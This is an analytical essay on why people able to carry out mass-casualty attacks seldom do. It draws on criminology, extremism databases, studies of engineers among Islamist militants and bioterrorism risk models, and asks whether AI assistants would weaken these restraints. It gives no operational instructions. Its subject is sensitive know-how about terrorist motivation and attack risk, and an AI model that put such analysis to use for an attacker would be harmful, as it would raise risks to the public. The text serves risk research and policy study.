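# Why people able to commit mass-casualty attacks rarely do, and what AI assistants change

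## Why people able to kill many seldom try

A mass-casualty attack is meant to kill or injure many people at once. Armed groups, cults and people acting alone have carried out such attacks, mostly with guns, bombs and vehicles. Attacks that require substantial technical expertise are much rarer, even though more people have that expertise today than a generation ago. Criminologists and terrorism researchers have long asked why so few of these people try. The question now has practical importance because of AI assistants, general-purpose systems that answer questions and carry out tasks in conversation. An assistant that supplies skill could make attacks more frequent if lack of skill was what kept people from killing on a large scale, but it may change little if something else kept them from it.

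Most attempts to quantify how rarely capable people carry out attacks come from biology. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (February 2026), an article based on interviews with biosecurity experts. Yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. In the article, Steph Batalis of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology inferred that people can have the skill without the wish to use it. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, thinks that anyone who studies terrorism should begin by asking "why there is so little of it". Manheim's answer begins with the observation that most people are busy and do not want to commit terrorism.

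How much there is to explain depends on how many people are able to carry out such an attack, and expert estimates differ widely. Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, asked two experts about the number in the United States, and their answers ranged from fewer than a hundred to tens of thousands. If the low figure is right, a lack of skill and access explains most of the rarity, but if the high figure is right, something else is holding tens of thousands of people back. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a risk model from the research organisation GovAI, favours the higher range. Its central estimate is about 89,000 able people worldwide, with a chance of roughly 1 per cent a year that any of them makes an attempt. Both figures rest on judgement, and the range for the first is 23,000 to 405,000.

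### Four barriers

The most obvious possible explanation is a lack of skill. A would-be attacker may lack tacit knowledge as well as facts. People gain tacit knowledge through practice and from one another, and written instructions do not fully convey it.

Ideology is a barrier because few belief systems recommend killing as many people as possible. Righetti notes that most terrorists do not aim for the highest death toll. Many may care more about drawing attention to a cause, and simpler attacks do that well enough. Olvera argues that people who want to do harm still weigh drawbacks against benefits, and that a biological weapon is a poor choice for almost any goal they might have.

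Organization covers the money, division of labour and discipline needed to carry out a plan. A lone actor, who plans or carries out an attack without direct help from a group, lacks most of these. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026), a study of how smaller wars and armed groups could lead to catastrophe, argues that practical obstacles of this sort have historically been the main barrier and that knowledge has rarely been the only thing missing.

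The remaining candidate is social embedding, meaning a person's ties to family, friends, work and institutions. These ties give people something to lose, which may weaken the wish to attack enough that no plan ever forms. They also surround people with others who may notice a plan once it exists. A person can have one of these restraints without the other. Someone who has lost a job and expects nothing from the future may still live with a sister who sees that something is wrong. A respected scientist with a career to protect may work unobserved because no colleague has a reason to look closely.

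Social ties can restrain groups as well as individuals. Kempkey and colleagues point out that terrorist groups close to a local population have reason to avoid indiscriminate slaughter, since it would alienate the people who give them recruits, resources and legitimacy. Ties can also expose a plot. Kempkey and colleagues note that a human mentor can answer a plotter's questions and correct mistakes, but every conversation risks exposure. An AI assistant can answer the questions without another person learning of the plan. It might therefore make a plotter less likely to be noticed without changing what the plotter stands to lose.

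### Where the barriers enter expected harm

To say what difference a barrier makes, one needs a way to connect it to the harm. Kempkey and colleagues use a standard decomposition from risk assessment:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

The attempt rate is how often non-state actors attempt a catastrophic attack. The success rate is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and severity is the size of the harm when it does. Because the terms multiply, halving any one of them halves the expected harm, and a barrier that holds one term near zero makes the other two almost irrelevant. The barriers fall on the terms roughly like this:

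| Barrier | Term it mainly lowers | Further effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of skill | Success rate | Attempt rate, because people seldom begin what they expect to fail at; severity, because crude attacks do less harm |
| Absence of an ideology that favours mass death | Attempt rate | Severity, because attackers with limited aims choose limited attacks |
| Lack of organization | Success rate | Attempt rate and severity, because some plans need many hands |
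| Embedding: something to lose | Attempt rate | Severity, where a group fears losing its supporters |
| Embedding: people who may notice | Success rate | Attempt rate, where fear of discovery deters |

Skill is the hardest factor to place in this scheme because it also affects the attempt rate. Righetti argues that a person who expects a year of work and a 1 per cent chance of success is less likely to start than one who expects three months and 20 per cent. So an assistant could increase the number of attempts without strengthening anyone's desire to kill. Kempkey and colleagues therefore count AI help with planning under both terms. They call a near-term rise in either one "a realistic possibility", and consider it likely once AI systems can carry out long tasks on their own. They are more doubtful about a rise in severity, since a plan still has to overcome physical obstacles. Their ratings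 express confidence that a term will rise, not how large the rise will be, so a "likely" rise may be tiny.

The attempt rate is the number of actors multiplied by the number of attempts each one makes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) calculates this rate for computer crime with and without AI. The rate rises with AI in most of its scenarios but falls in one espionage scenario. A criminal who sends fraudulent messages can try thousands of times, but someone who attempts a mass killing rarely stays free to try again, so the number of people who try probably matters more for mass killings.

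### Ability and motive

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, attributes the rarity of mass-casualty attacks to the kind of person who is able to commit them. He starts from "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay that Bill Joy, then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published in *Wired* in 2000. Joy argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics pose greater dangers than the twentieth century's weapons of mass destruction (The Register, 2000). Those weapons required scarce materials, protected information or large-scale programmes. Joy wrote that the new technologies would "not require large facilities or rare raw materials", and that the result would be a "surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals".

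Joy's complaint in that passage is mostly about materials and facilities. Amodei draws a more general principle from it, that large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability. As long as only a small set of highly trained people have the ability, few individuals will have both. He adds that ability and motive may be negatively correlated, so that able people are less likely than others to be willing. The person who could release a plague is probably a resourceful molecular biologist with a doctorate, a promising career, a stable and disciplined personality and "a lot to lose". There are exceptions, such as the Unabomber Theodore Kaczynski, the biodefence researcher Bruce Ivins and, among groups, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, but Amodei thinks such cases become huge stories because they are so unusual.

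Two restraints sit side by side in that portrait. The career is social embedding in its first job. The stable and disciplined personality is a matter of selection, since people without it tend not to finish a long scientific training. A capable assistant would remove neither restraint from the biologists. It would give their ability to people who have neither the career nor the discipline, and this is what Amodei means by saying that AI "will break the correlation between ability and motive". The "disturbed loner" would rise to the level of the expert. If many such people exist and killing on a vast scale becomes easy, Amodei writes, "sooner or later one of them will do it". The supporting comparison is with school shootings, which demand little ability and do happen. (Amodei takes the evidence that many terrorists are fairly well educated to be compatible with this, on the ground that only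 able people could have succeeded so far.)

Righetti makes the opposite assumption about experts. In that model, 0.3 in every million biologists with laboratory doctorates would attempt an epidemic attack in a given year, against 0.03 in every million science and engineering graduates. Biologists are more aware of the option and more likely to succeed, which makes an attempt more worthwhile. The estimates are very uncertain, ranging from 0.03 to 3 for the biologists and from 0.003 to 0.3 for the graduates, so the ranges overlap. Righetti and Amodei do not quite contradict each other, because Amodei is discussing the wish to kill many people and Righetti is discussing attempts by one method. Biologists could be less likely than other people to want to kill many and still account for most of the attempts that require biology, simply because others do not consider it. In that case, part of the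 gap would close as assistants improved. Righetti's scenario allows for this by doubling the graduates' attempt rate once an assistant can coach them.

### The patience objection

Amodei also raises what he calls "the best objection" to his own view, which is that bad actors may never use a model that could in principle help them. The people it would help most are unskilled and often disturbed, and most of them lack the patience for a project that takes months even with guidance at every step. They may also not want to carry out a biological attack, because it could infect the attacker, does not suit the military-style fantasies common among violent people, and is hard to aim at a chosen victim. Amodei adds that mass murderers follow something like fashions. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, mass shootings became more common in the following decades, and no change in technology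 explains the shift.

Amodei replies that this is "very flimsy protection to rely on". Motives can change for any reason or none, and attackers have already used language models, though not for biology. Ideologically committed terrorists are often patient, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were. Even if the motive is very rare, one person who has it is enough. Amodei would bet against attacks happening as soon as they become widely possible, but he sees a serious risk when the chances are added up over millions of people and several years.

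The reply makes a stronger case about rarity than about patience. The hijackers had an organization behind them and an ideology that called for the attack, so their example does not show that an isolated, unskilled person would see a long project through. School shootings do not show this either, because they require little patience or skill. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices. Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, cites a similar complaint by Cassidy Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, that attention to a single "lone wolf virus terrorist" leaves states and terrorist groups under-examined. Still, the objection rests on a guess about how many people would persist, which nobody has measured.

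### An example with invented numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on that guess. If, in a population of 10 million, 1 person in 1,000 is able to carry out a certain kind of mass-casualty attack and 1 in 100,000 is willing, there are 10,000 able people and 100 willing ones. The expected number of people who are both is the number of willing people multiplied by the share of them who are able.

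| Invented case | Calculation | Expected number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Ability and willingness are independent | 100 × 1/1,000 | 0.1 |
| The willing are a tenth as likely as others to be able | 100 × 1/10,000 | 0.01 |
| Ability stops mattering | 100 × 1 | 100 |
| Ability stops mattering, but only 1 in 1,000 of the willing persists | 100 × 1 × 1/1,000 | 0.1 |

An expected number of 0.1 means one such person, on average, for every ten populations of this size. The negative correlation reduces the expected number by a factor of ten. The rarity of ability reduces it far more, by a factor of a thousand, so Amodei's conclusion would largely hold even if the two traits were independent.

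The third row matches a thought experiment in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which imagines that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make from common materials. Even if nearly everyone refrained, an "apocalyptic residual" of people would act to destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them, and cities would be lost to them, to extortionists and to the merely curious. In the most extreme version, making the weapon takes an afternoon and requires neither skill nor patience.

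The last row includes persistence again, and the figure returns to 0.1. This comparison assumes that people in the first row have already shown persistence by acquiring the ability. If persistence were a separate hurdle for them too, the starting figure would be 0.0001, and removing the skill barrier would still multiply the danger a thousandfold. The last row's figure is also ten times the 0.01 in the second row. The share who persist could also change. If an assistant made the work shorter or less discouraging, so that 1 in 100 persisted, the expected number would be 1.

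The effect of removing one barrier therefore depends on which barriers remain and on whether the same change weakens them. The binding constraint is the barrier whose removal, with the others left in place, would most increase attacks. Righetti's model works the same way, but with estimates instead of invented numbers. In it, a hypothetical assistant that coached people in both laboratory work and planning would raise the number of able people about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly probability of an epidemic from a lone attack would rise only about sevenfold, from 0.15 to 1.05 per cent, because Righetti assumes that the newly able people are less inclined to try.

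The remaining barriers also affect who is likely to attack. *Who Should We Fear More*, a mathematical model of biological risk, treats an attack as a chain of steps in a world with far more weak actors than powerful ones. When the chain is long, the attacker is likely to be powerful, but as the steps become fewer, weaker actors quickly become the more likely attackers. It is harder to establish which barrier has prevented real attacks. Batalis told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks ever, too few to tell whether a lack of knowledge stopped everyone else.

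## Jobs, families and other ties as restraints

Highly technical attacks are so rare that evidence on what restrains people has to come from more ordinary violence. According to social control theory in criminology, people obey the law because of their bonds to others and to conventional life. Researchers who use the theory largely set motives aside and study what holds people back. The penalties they consider are mostly informal, such as a family's dismay or the loss of a good reputation.

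### Hirschi's four bonds

The best-known version of the theory comes from Travis Hirschi's *Causes of Delinquency* (1969). *When Extremists Become Violent* (Becker, 2019) applies it to political extremists. Hirschi described four bonds. Attachment is an emotional connection to family and other law-abiding people. Commitment is what a person has invested in a conventional future, for instance in a qualification or a career. Involvement is the time a person spends on work, study and other ordinary activities. Belief is acceptance of society's moral rules. If any of the four is weak, a person has less reason to hold back.

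For a microbiologist with a permanent post, attachment means a partner, perhaps children, and colleagues and students whose good opinion matters. Commitment is probably the strongest of the four, because the scientist has spent a decade or more training for a career that an attack would end. This is most of what Amodei means when he says such a person has a lot to lose. Involvement is harder to apply, because long days in a laboratory leave little time for a secret project but also keep the scientist's skills fresh. Belief covers the ordinary rule against killing and the professional conviction that research should do good, although it is hard to know whether scientific training strengthens that conviction or attracts people who already hold it.

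Robert Sampson and John Laub adapted the theory to adult life. They argued that bonds form and break as people grow older, and that stable work, marriage and military service can each draw a person towards a conventional life. But Becker cites research by Bersani and Doherty, who found that in some circumstances divorce makes crime more likely than never having married.

Sampson and Laub's version matters here because scientists who lose a job or a marriage keep their skills. Scientists as a group could therefore have strong ties while a few of them, at any given moment, have the ability to carry out an attack and almost none of the restraint that ties provide.

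### Two tests on American extremists

The closest statistical tests use the Profiles of Individual Radicalization in the United States (PIRUS) database. A terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland built it from newspapers, websites and other public sources. It covers people who radicalized in the United States and whose conduct was linked to their ideology. Each had also been arrested or indicted, had died because of their ideological activities, had belonged to a designated terrorist organisation, or had associated with an extremist group whose leaders had been indicted. The database includes far-right, far-left, Islamist and single-issue extremists.

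Both tests compare violent extremists with nonviolent ones. The violent group includes people who killed or injured someone and people who clearly meant to but failed. The nonviolent group includes vandals, tax protesters and people who damaged property while taking care to hurt nobody. Because a failed plot counts the same as a completed one, the comparison is mostly about willingness, so it bears on the attempt rate in the risk formula and has little to do with the success rate.

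LaFree, Jensen and colleagues (2018), in *Correlates of Violent Political Extremism in the United States*, analysed 1,473 people from the database. A lack of stable employment, radical peers, a history of mental illness and a criminal record were each associated with violence after adjustment for the other factors. Education, marital status and having radical relatives were not.

The size of these associations appears in an earlier report by members of the same team on the same number of cases, Jensen and LaFree (2016), in *Empirical Assessment of Domestic Radicalization (EADR)*. They used logistic regression, which relates the probability of violence, p, to a set of characteristics x:

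ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The odds of violence are p / (1 − p). Raising e to the power of a characteristic's coefficient, b, gives its odds ratio, the factor by which the odds are multiplied when that characteristic is present and the others stay the same. Stable employment had a coefficient of −0.560, which gives an odds ratio of about 0.57. Membership of a clique, meaning a close-knit and insular group of fellow extremists, had a coefficient of 0.908, which gives an odds ratio of about 2.5. If 60 per cent of a group were violent, stable employment would correspond to a fall to about 46 per cent and clique membership to a rise to about 79 per cent.

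Becker used a later edition of PIRUS and a sample of 1,757 extremists, 60 per cent of whom were violent. Becker tested eleven indicators of social control and seven of social learning, a rival theory that people learn violence from those around them. Married extremists had lower odds of violence (odds ratio 0.71), while former gang members (1.75) and members of extremist groups (1.33) had higher odds. Work history was associated with less violence in a simple comparison, but the link was no longer clear after adjustment for the other variables.

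| Characteristic | Odds ratio in Jensen and LaFree | Odds ratio in Becker |
|---|---|---|
| Steady work | 0.57 | No clear link |
| Married | No clear link | 0.71 |
| Student | Not tested | 0.75 (weak evidence) |
| Military service | No clear link | No clear link |
| Abuse in childhood | No clear link | No clear link |
| Clique of fellow extremists | 2.5 | No clear link |
| Member of an extremist group | Not tested | 1.33 |
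| Past gang membership | Not tested | 1.75 |

The two studies use the same database but disagree about which ties matter. Some of the disagreement may come from measurement. Jensen and LaFree sorted people into those with stable work and those without, while Becker used a four-step scale. Becker's clique variable recorded when a person joined, and Becker's model also included a separate variable for group membership. The studies also used different methods to fill in missing data. But a strong effect of work or marriage should have appeared in both studies despite these differences.

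The marriage result is modest, and the standard error Becker reports implies a 95 per cent interval from about 0.53 to 0.95, so the true association could be large or very small. A study that tests eleven independent indicators at the usual 5 per cent threshold also has a 43 per cent chance of at least one false positive. Becker's only other clear result for social control was that people with more developed radical beliefs were more often violent, with the odds of violence rising by about 12 per cent for each step on a scale from 0 to 5. Becker reads this as a sign of a weak bond of belief, but it could equally be evidence about ideology.

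When Jensen and LaFree looked only at cases after 2000, the link between stable work and nonviolence disappeared. They think this is because the later extremists were younger and many had not been in the workforce for long. That explanation is plausible, but the finding still depends on older cases.

### What the comparisons leave out

Neither study looks at mass-casualty attacks separately. Both count someone who meant to injure one person the same as someone who meant to kill hundreds, and the ties that deter an assault may not deter a mass killing.

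Both studies are also correlational, and the timing of their measurements makes it hard to separate cause from effect. Jensen and LaFree recorded marital status when a person's extremism became public, and employment in the period leading up to it. Someone planning violence may stop going to work or leave a spouse, in which case the broken tie is a result of the plan. Becker also notes Gill and Young's suggestion that ideologues, fund-raisers and skilled members of extremist groups stay out of violence because the group needs to keep them, which would have nothing to do with a job or family outside the group.

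Missing information is also a serious problem. In Becker's sample, marital status was missing for 39 per cent of people, work history for 59 per cent and closeness to family for 73 per cent. Reporters investigate a killer's life much more thoroughly than a vandal's. If they mention a history of dismissals only when the person has killed someone, unstable work will seem linked to violence even if it isn't. Jensen and LaFree repeated their analysis with four treatments of the missing data, and both stable employment and clique membership remained significant. This suggests that their results don't depend on how the gaps were filled, but no method of filling them can correct for what journalists chose to leave out.

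The larger problem is that ties may have their main effect before anyone enters the database. PIRUS does not include people whose marriage and career prevented any interest in extremism, so comparisons within it could miss that effect. A comparison by Jensen and LaFree offers a partial check. They found that economic deprivation and low educational attainment were no more common among the extremists than in the general population, although criminal activity before radicalization was. That comparison does not cover marriage, friendship or whether someone had a career worth protecting.

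A newer database from the research organisation CNA (2025) contains 319 domestic violent extremists and prioritises trauma and other life experiences, which PIRUS covers thinly. A database of only violent people can show how common broken ties are among them, but not whether broken ties are more common among them than among nonviolent people.

### Why ties can also recruit

Bad company is the more consistent signal in the two studies. The explanation in Ronald Akers's social learning theory is that people learn violence as they learn other behaviour, by spending time with others who practise or justify it, imitating what they see, and finding that it brings approval. A gang provides all of this. Becker points out that the former gang members in PIRUS were on average well past the age at which people usually leave gangs, so what they learned there may have lasted longer than their membership.

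All of Hirschi's bonds can form inside an extremist group. Members grow fond of one another and build reputations they would hate to lose. They spend their evenings with the group and come to share its moral rules. Loyalty can keep a recruit from letting down a cell, just as it keeps a scientist from disgracing a laboratory. These ties also remove a chance of discovery, since fellow extremists have little reason to report a plan that an outsider might notice. Counting a person's ties therefore reveals little about restraint unless one also knows whom the ties are with.

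Peers seem to matter more than relatives. Jensen and LaFree found no clear effect of having radical family members, and they concluded that the path to violence is social even for many people who end up acting alone.

A broken tie can also supply a motive. Jensen and LaFree's team reconstructed 56 life histories and looked for combinations of circumstances that led to violence. A sense that one's community was a victim and a radical change in how the person understood the world both appeared necessary. Most of the eight routes they identified also included psychological and emotional vulnerability, which came from a loss of personal significance, trauma or a collective crisis. The analysis did not account for 15 of the 35 violent cases. Still, it suggests that the end of a career can remove a reason to hold back, as Hirschi would expect, and may also leave someone looking for another way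 to matter.

### Engineers among Islamist extremists

Evidence about engineers is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that trained people have too much to lose. Gambetta and Hertog found in *Engineers of jihad* that a disproportionate share of Islamist radicals had an engineering background. Engineering is prestigious in much of the Muslim world and has high entry requirements, so these radicals' training should have given them a stake in conventional life.

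Gambetta and Hertog's original study covered 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world, from 30 nationalities. They could trace the education of 284, of whom 196 (69 per cent) had at least begun higher education. Even if everyone whose education is unknown had no higher education, the figure would be 48.5 per cent, compared with an enrolment rate of about 12 per cent in the Arab world in the 1980s. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Engineers of Jihad* (2009), Hertog reported a fourfold excess over the general population in a talk, which is consistent with these figures.

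More surprisingly, 78 of the 178 people whose subject Gambetta and Hertog could establish were engineers, or 44 per cent. Engineers made up 18 per cent of male students in the countries where a comparison was possible, so the odds that a graduate in the sample was an engineer were about three and a half times those for male students generally. The pattern also held among extremists living in the West, where engineers made up 59 per cent of the graduates with a known subject, although there were only 22 such graduates.

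This does not make engineers dangerous as a group. Gambetta told Jackson (2008), in *Against The Grain*, that a Muslim engineer's chance of becoming a violent Islamist was minuscule, though two to four times that of other graduates. A restraint can hold for almost everyone in a profession and still be weaker there than in other professions.

Gambetta and Hertog looked for evidence that violent groups recruit engineers for their technical skill and found none. Recruiters cared more about trust and personality, many engineers in Hamas held management posts with no technical function, and most attacks required little expertise. Groups with many engineers were no more destructive than groups with few. Chance and friendship networks cannot explain the concentration of engineers either, because it appears in clusters of militants that formed independently of one another.

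Gambetta and Hertog favour two causes that reinforce each other. One is blocked careers. From the 1970s, Middle Eastern governments that had promised development failed to provide the professional jobs that ambitious graduates expected, and corruption determined who got the jobs that existed. Saudi engineers, by contrast, had good prospects, and only 2 of the 20 Saudi militants whose field of study is known had studied engineering.

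The other cause is traits that appear somewhat more often among engineers, including a dislike of ambiguity and a preference for an orderly, hierarchical society. The evidence for these traits is indirect. In a 1984 survey of male American academics, the odds of being both conservative and religious were seven times as high for engineers as for social scientists. Engineers were also almost absent from violent left-wing groups outside the Muslim world, which had many other graduates. Blocked careers alone would not explain that difference.

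The two explanations affect the view that able people are unlikely to be willing in different ways. The blocked-careers explanation fits social control theory well. Commitment to a career restrains people only while they believe the career is available, so the theory would predict the Saudi exception. The explanation based on traits is harder to reconcile with Amodei's account of the restrained expert, which relies partly on a stable and disciplined personality. If Gambetta and Hertog are right, a liking for discipline and order can accompany extremism under some conditions.

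### Are successful attackers a selected group?

Amodei responds to the evidence that some terrorists were educated by arguing that only able people could have succeeded so far. His reasoning is sound, and invented numbers for a population of a million illustrate it.

| Invented group | People | Willing to attack | Chance of success | Expected successful attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able | 100,000 | 10 | 1 in 2 | 5 |
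| Less able | 900,000 | 360 | 1 in 100 | 3.6 |

People able to carry out an attack are a quarter as likely as others to be willing to, and they make up fewer than 3 per cent of those who want to attack. Yet they account for 58 per cent of those who succeed. A researcher who studied only successful attackers would wrongly conclude that able people are more likely to be willing.

If the reply is right, educated people should also be more common among those who succeed at difficult attacks than among those who merely join a group or try and fail. Gambetta and Hertog's main sample does not fit this prediction well. It consists of members of violent groups, whether or not they ever carried out an attack, and most of the attacks by such groups were simple, so these people cannot have been selected for success at a hard task.

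Recruiters' choices might instead explain the high share of educated people among known terrorists. Al-Qaeda's founding rules from the late 1980s gave preference to members with a college degree, and a training manual listed patience, discipline and intelligence among the qualities to look for. If such groups could choose among many volunteers, they would end up with educated members even if educated people seldom volunteered. Prominent members also leave more biographical records than foot soldiers do. Amodei's argument could therefore still hold if it relied on recruitment and record-keeping, rather than success, to explain the pattern. But neither explains why engineers so outnumber doctors and scientists, who would also meet a recruiter's standards for education or intelligence.

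Evidence on people who plotted attacks in the West supports Amodei's view more. Gambetta and Hertog's Western sample included 265 people who had come to the authorities' attention for carrying out or planning attacks, whether or not they succeeded. Only 12.5 per cent had any known higher education, although university attendance is much more common in Western countries. One would expect this if the less demanding criterion for inclusion let in less educated people. The figure may be too low, since Gambetta and Hertog could find the education of only 54 people. They also offer another explanation, that graduates in the West had better careers.

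The PIRUS results are a further test of whether education makes people less willing, because they count failed and foiled plots as violence. If it did, educated extremists should have been violent less often than other extremists, but LaFree and colleagues found no significant difference. This is weak evidence against a general negative correlation between education and willingness, at least among people who are already extremists. It is barely relevant to Amodei's narrower claim about highly trained scientists, because the education scale in Jensen and LaFree's analysis ended at "college degree or higher", which put a virologist in the same category as any other graduate.

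The nearest evidence on such people comes from the study of engineers. Graduates in medicine, pharmacology and the basic sciences were common in nonviolent Islamist movements. The violent groups had only 23 of them, about 13 per cent of the members with a known subject, compared with roughly 10 per cent of male students in Egypt and Jordan. These graduates had faced much the same professional disappointments as the engineers and were also drawn to Islamist politics, but they kept mostly to its peaceful forms. Since both groups had lost careers, Gambetta and Hertog attribute the difference to traits. If they are right, the doctors and scientists were restrained less by the careers they stood to lose than by the traits of the people who chose those subjects.

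## Ideology and the wish for mass death

Careers and families can only restrain people who might otherwise attack, and there may be very few of those. Nobody has counted the people who want mass death, but the frequency of simple attacks gives a rough indication. Driving a car into a crowd takes almost no skill, money or help. If many people wanted to kill large numbers of strangers and lacked only the skill, such attacks would be much more common.

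### Jenkins's arithmetic

Brian Michael Jenkins, a terrorism specialist at the RAND Corporation, applied this test to the United States in *Why Aren't There More Terrorist Attacks Like the One in London?*, a commentary on the June 2017 London Bridge attack. Pew surveys had found that 5 per cent of America's estimated 3.3 million Muslims had a favourable view of violent jihadist groups. They also found that 7 per cent thought suicide bombing and other terrorist tactics "sometimes justified", and 1 per cent thought them often justified. Jenkins used the 5 per cent figure to estimate that roughly 60,000 adult men viewed such groups favourably.

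The 20 jihadist attacks in the United States since September 2001 had killed an average of five people each. If all 60,000 men had attacked with the same result, 300,000 people would have died, and 1 per cent of them would have been enough to exceed the toll of 11 September. In nearly sixteen years, however, only 25 people carried out attacks, and they killed fewer than 100. That is about 1 in 2,400 of the supposed sympathisers, or 0.04 per cent. (Jenkins gives a far smaller percentage, but that is a slip in the arithmetic.)

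Police work explains part of the gap. Jenkins reports that American investigators thwarted more than three-quarters of plots. If the foiled plots involved as few people as the completed ones, somewhat more than 100 people tried to attack, still only about 1 in 600. Some of them might never have gone through with it. Arrests probably also deterred other people, whom no count of plots can include. But deterrence would have to be enormous to account for the remaining 59,900 or so.

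Lack of skill therefore cannot be the only barrier. The test is a weaker measure of how many people want mass death, because someone who hopes to kill thousands may see no point in killing five. Such a person would not appear in Jenkins's figures until a deadlier method became available to them.

At least one attacker considered a nuclear attack before carrying out a much simpler one. The sociologist Charles Kurzman (2011), in *Why Is It So Hard to Find a Suicide Bomber These Days?*, describes Mohammed Taheri-Azar, who drove into a crowd at the University of North Carolina in 2006. He had first wanted to join insurgents abroad. He then thought of becoming a military pilot and dropping a nuclear bomb on Washington, but his eyesight was too poor. He gave up on a handgun permit when he found that three friends would have to vouch for his character. His car attack injured nine people and killed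 nobody. One case proves little, but it suggests that some people who would prefer to cause a catastrophe carry out simple attacks instead.

### What a survey answer shows

Kurzman mentions a 2006 survey in which 24 per cent of Americans considered attacks on civilians justified. Nobody concludes from this that tens of millions of Americans are prepared to carry one out. A person who gives that answer may be thinking of a foreign war or expressing anger at a government. They risk nothing by answering, whereas an attacker usually loses their freedom or life. When only 5 per cent of people choose an answer, careless replies can also make up a noticeable share of that 5 per cent.

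Jenkins argues that support for violence and willingness to commit it overlap but are separate, and that extremist views are only one of the motives of those who act. We may learn more from surveys of support for violence about the people around a plotter than about the plotter. Where many people approve of an attack, fewer may be inclined to report a plot. That would raise an attacker's chance of success even if approval had little effect on the number of attackers.

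Willingness to fight is also different from a wish to massacre civilians. Hegghammer (2013) compared Western jihadists who attacked at home with those who joined insurgencies abroad. The data, which Hegghammer calls tentative, indicate that most preferred to fight abroad and only a minority attacked at home. Those who did had usually radicalized by fighting abroad or through contact with someone who had.

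### Why recruitment fails

In *The Missing Martyrs* (2011), Kurzman asks why so few Muslims have answered decades of calls to violence. By his calculation, global Islamist groups recruited fewer than 1 in 15,000 Muslims over a quarter of a century, and fewer than 1 in 100,000 in the decade after September 2001. The groups' leaders complained about how few joined. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who organised the September 2001 attacks for al-Qaeda, boasted to a reporter of a "Department of Martyrs", but claimed only "scores of volunteers", few of them suited to work in the West. American officials later testified that there were 19 hijackers because Mohammed could find and send no more. They testified after the CIA had interrogated him using methods widely regarded as torture, so their account deserves some caution. If it is right, the hijackers show that patient and committed terrorists exist, as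 Amodei argues, but that they are hard to find.

Kurzman's first explanation, that most Muslims oppose attacks on civilians, cannot be enough, since even 10 per cent support among a billion people would leave far more potential recruits than ever came forward. The second is that much of the support is shallow. Kurzman calls it "radical sheik", a pun on "radical chic", and compares bin Laden's appeal to that of Che Guevara, whose admirers seldom become guerrillas. Jenkins saw similarly shallow support online, where sympathisers can threaten their enemies, urge each other on and then switch off the computer.

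Al-Qaeda also has to compete for recruits, because even devout people who believe that Islam is in danger have other ways to act on that belief. Militants who do want an Islamic state can join the Taliban or Hamas, which have local aims and draw recruits away from al-Qaeda's global campaign. The second edition of Kurzman's book also counts liberal Islam among the barriers to recruitment. In a briefing for an American ambassador, *Chasing the Ghosts of Violent Extremism in the Middle East* (2018), Kurzman added that violent leaders were losing young people to television preachers and to nonviolent campaigns of personal piety.

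The Washington Times (2011) objected in a critical review that a shortage of recruits is little comfort when the threat persists. This objection is stronger the more harm one recruit can do. Kurzman's figures concern how many people might attack. Few recruits means few deaths when an attack kills about five people, but even one recruit would be a serious threat with a method that could kill a hundred thousand.

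According to Kurzman, territorial movements such as the IRA, the Basque group ETA and Hamas recruit best, and the military wing of Hamas reportedly grew to about 1 in 100 residents of Gaza after the group took control there in 2007. These movements also depend most on a particular population.

### Goals, supporters and the number of dead

That dependence may limit how many people a group is willing to kill. Piazza (2009), in *Is Islamist Terrorism More Dangerous?*, observed that casualty rates differ widely among Islamist groups, even though they share a broad ideology. Using a cross-national comparison and a study of Iraq after the 2003 invasion, Piazza divided the groups into two types. "Strategic" groups resemble secular movements seeking to liberate a nation or replace a regime. "Abstract/universal" groups belong to the al-Qaeda network and pursue goals that no single territory or government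 could satisfy. The high casualty rates came mainly from the al-Qaeda network.

Kempkey and colleagues' point about groups that need local supporters offers one reason. A movement that hopes to govern a place has to live with its people after an attack, whereas a movement fighting on behalf of all believers doesn't depend on any particular community. The Cato Unbound essay *Response to My Critics* (2010) argues that the IRA's choice of targets varied over time and depended above all on how its own communities saw the attacks. Those communities limited the violence, but they accepted some attacks that outsiders would call indiscriminate, including bombs in pubs that soldiers used.

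Supporters who live far away may have a similar effect. Piazza and LaFree (2019), in *Islamist Terrorism, Diaspora Links and Casualty Rates*, analysed between 77,000 and 82,000 attacks from 1970 to 2016. Attacks by Islamist groups with ties to emigrant communities were less deadly, which Piazza and LaFree attribute to restraint imposed by those communities. Emigrants support these groups and may suffer a backlash where they live after an especially bloody attack. The influence could also run the other way, since a group that kills fewer people will find it easier to keep supporters abroad.

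*Lethal Beliefs* (Levy, 2021) puts more weight on ideology and argues that jihadist groups are deadlier because their beliefs are more intense. But Levy judges intensity partly by how ideology shapes a group's goals, which are also central to Piazza's explanation, so the two explanations overlap. They differ most over groups that have intense beliefs and answer to a local population, from which Piazza would expect more restraint than Levy would. The finding about emigrant communities favours Piazza, though it concerns supporters abroad and does not measure intensity of belief.

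Casualty counts are an imperfect guide to what a group wants, because they also depend on its skill, its weapons and the police response. Still, the evidence suggests that a violent ideology alone does not make a group want unlimited killing. It also matters whether the group's goals depend on people who would stop supporting it if it killed on that scale. Apocalyptic belief, such as Aum Shinrikyo's, is the extreme case, because it can make mass death part of the goal.

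### Comrades or causes

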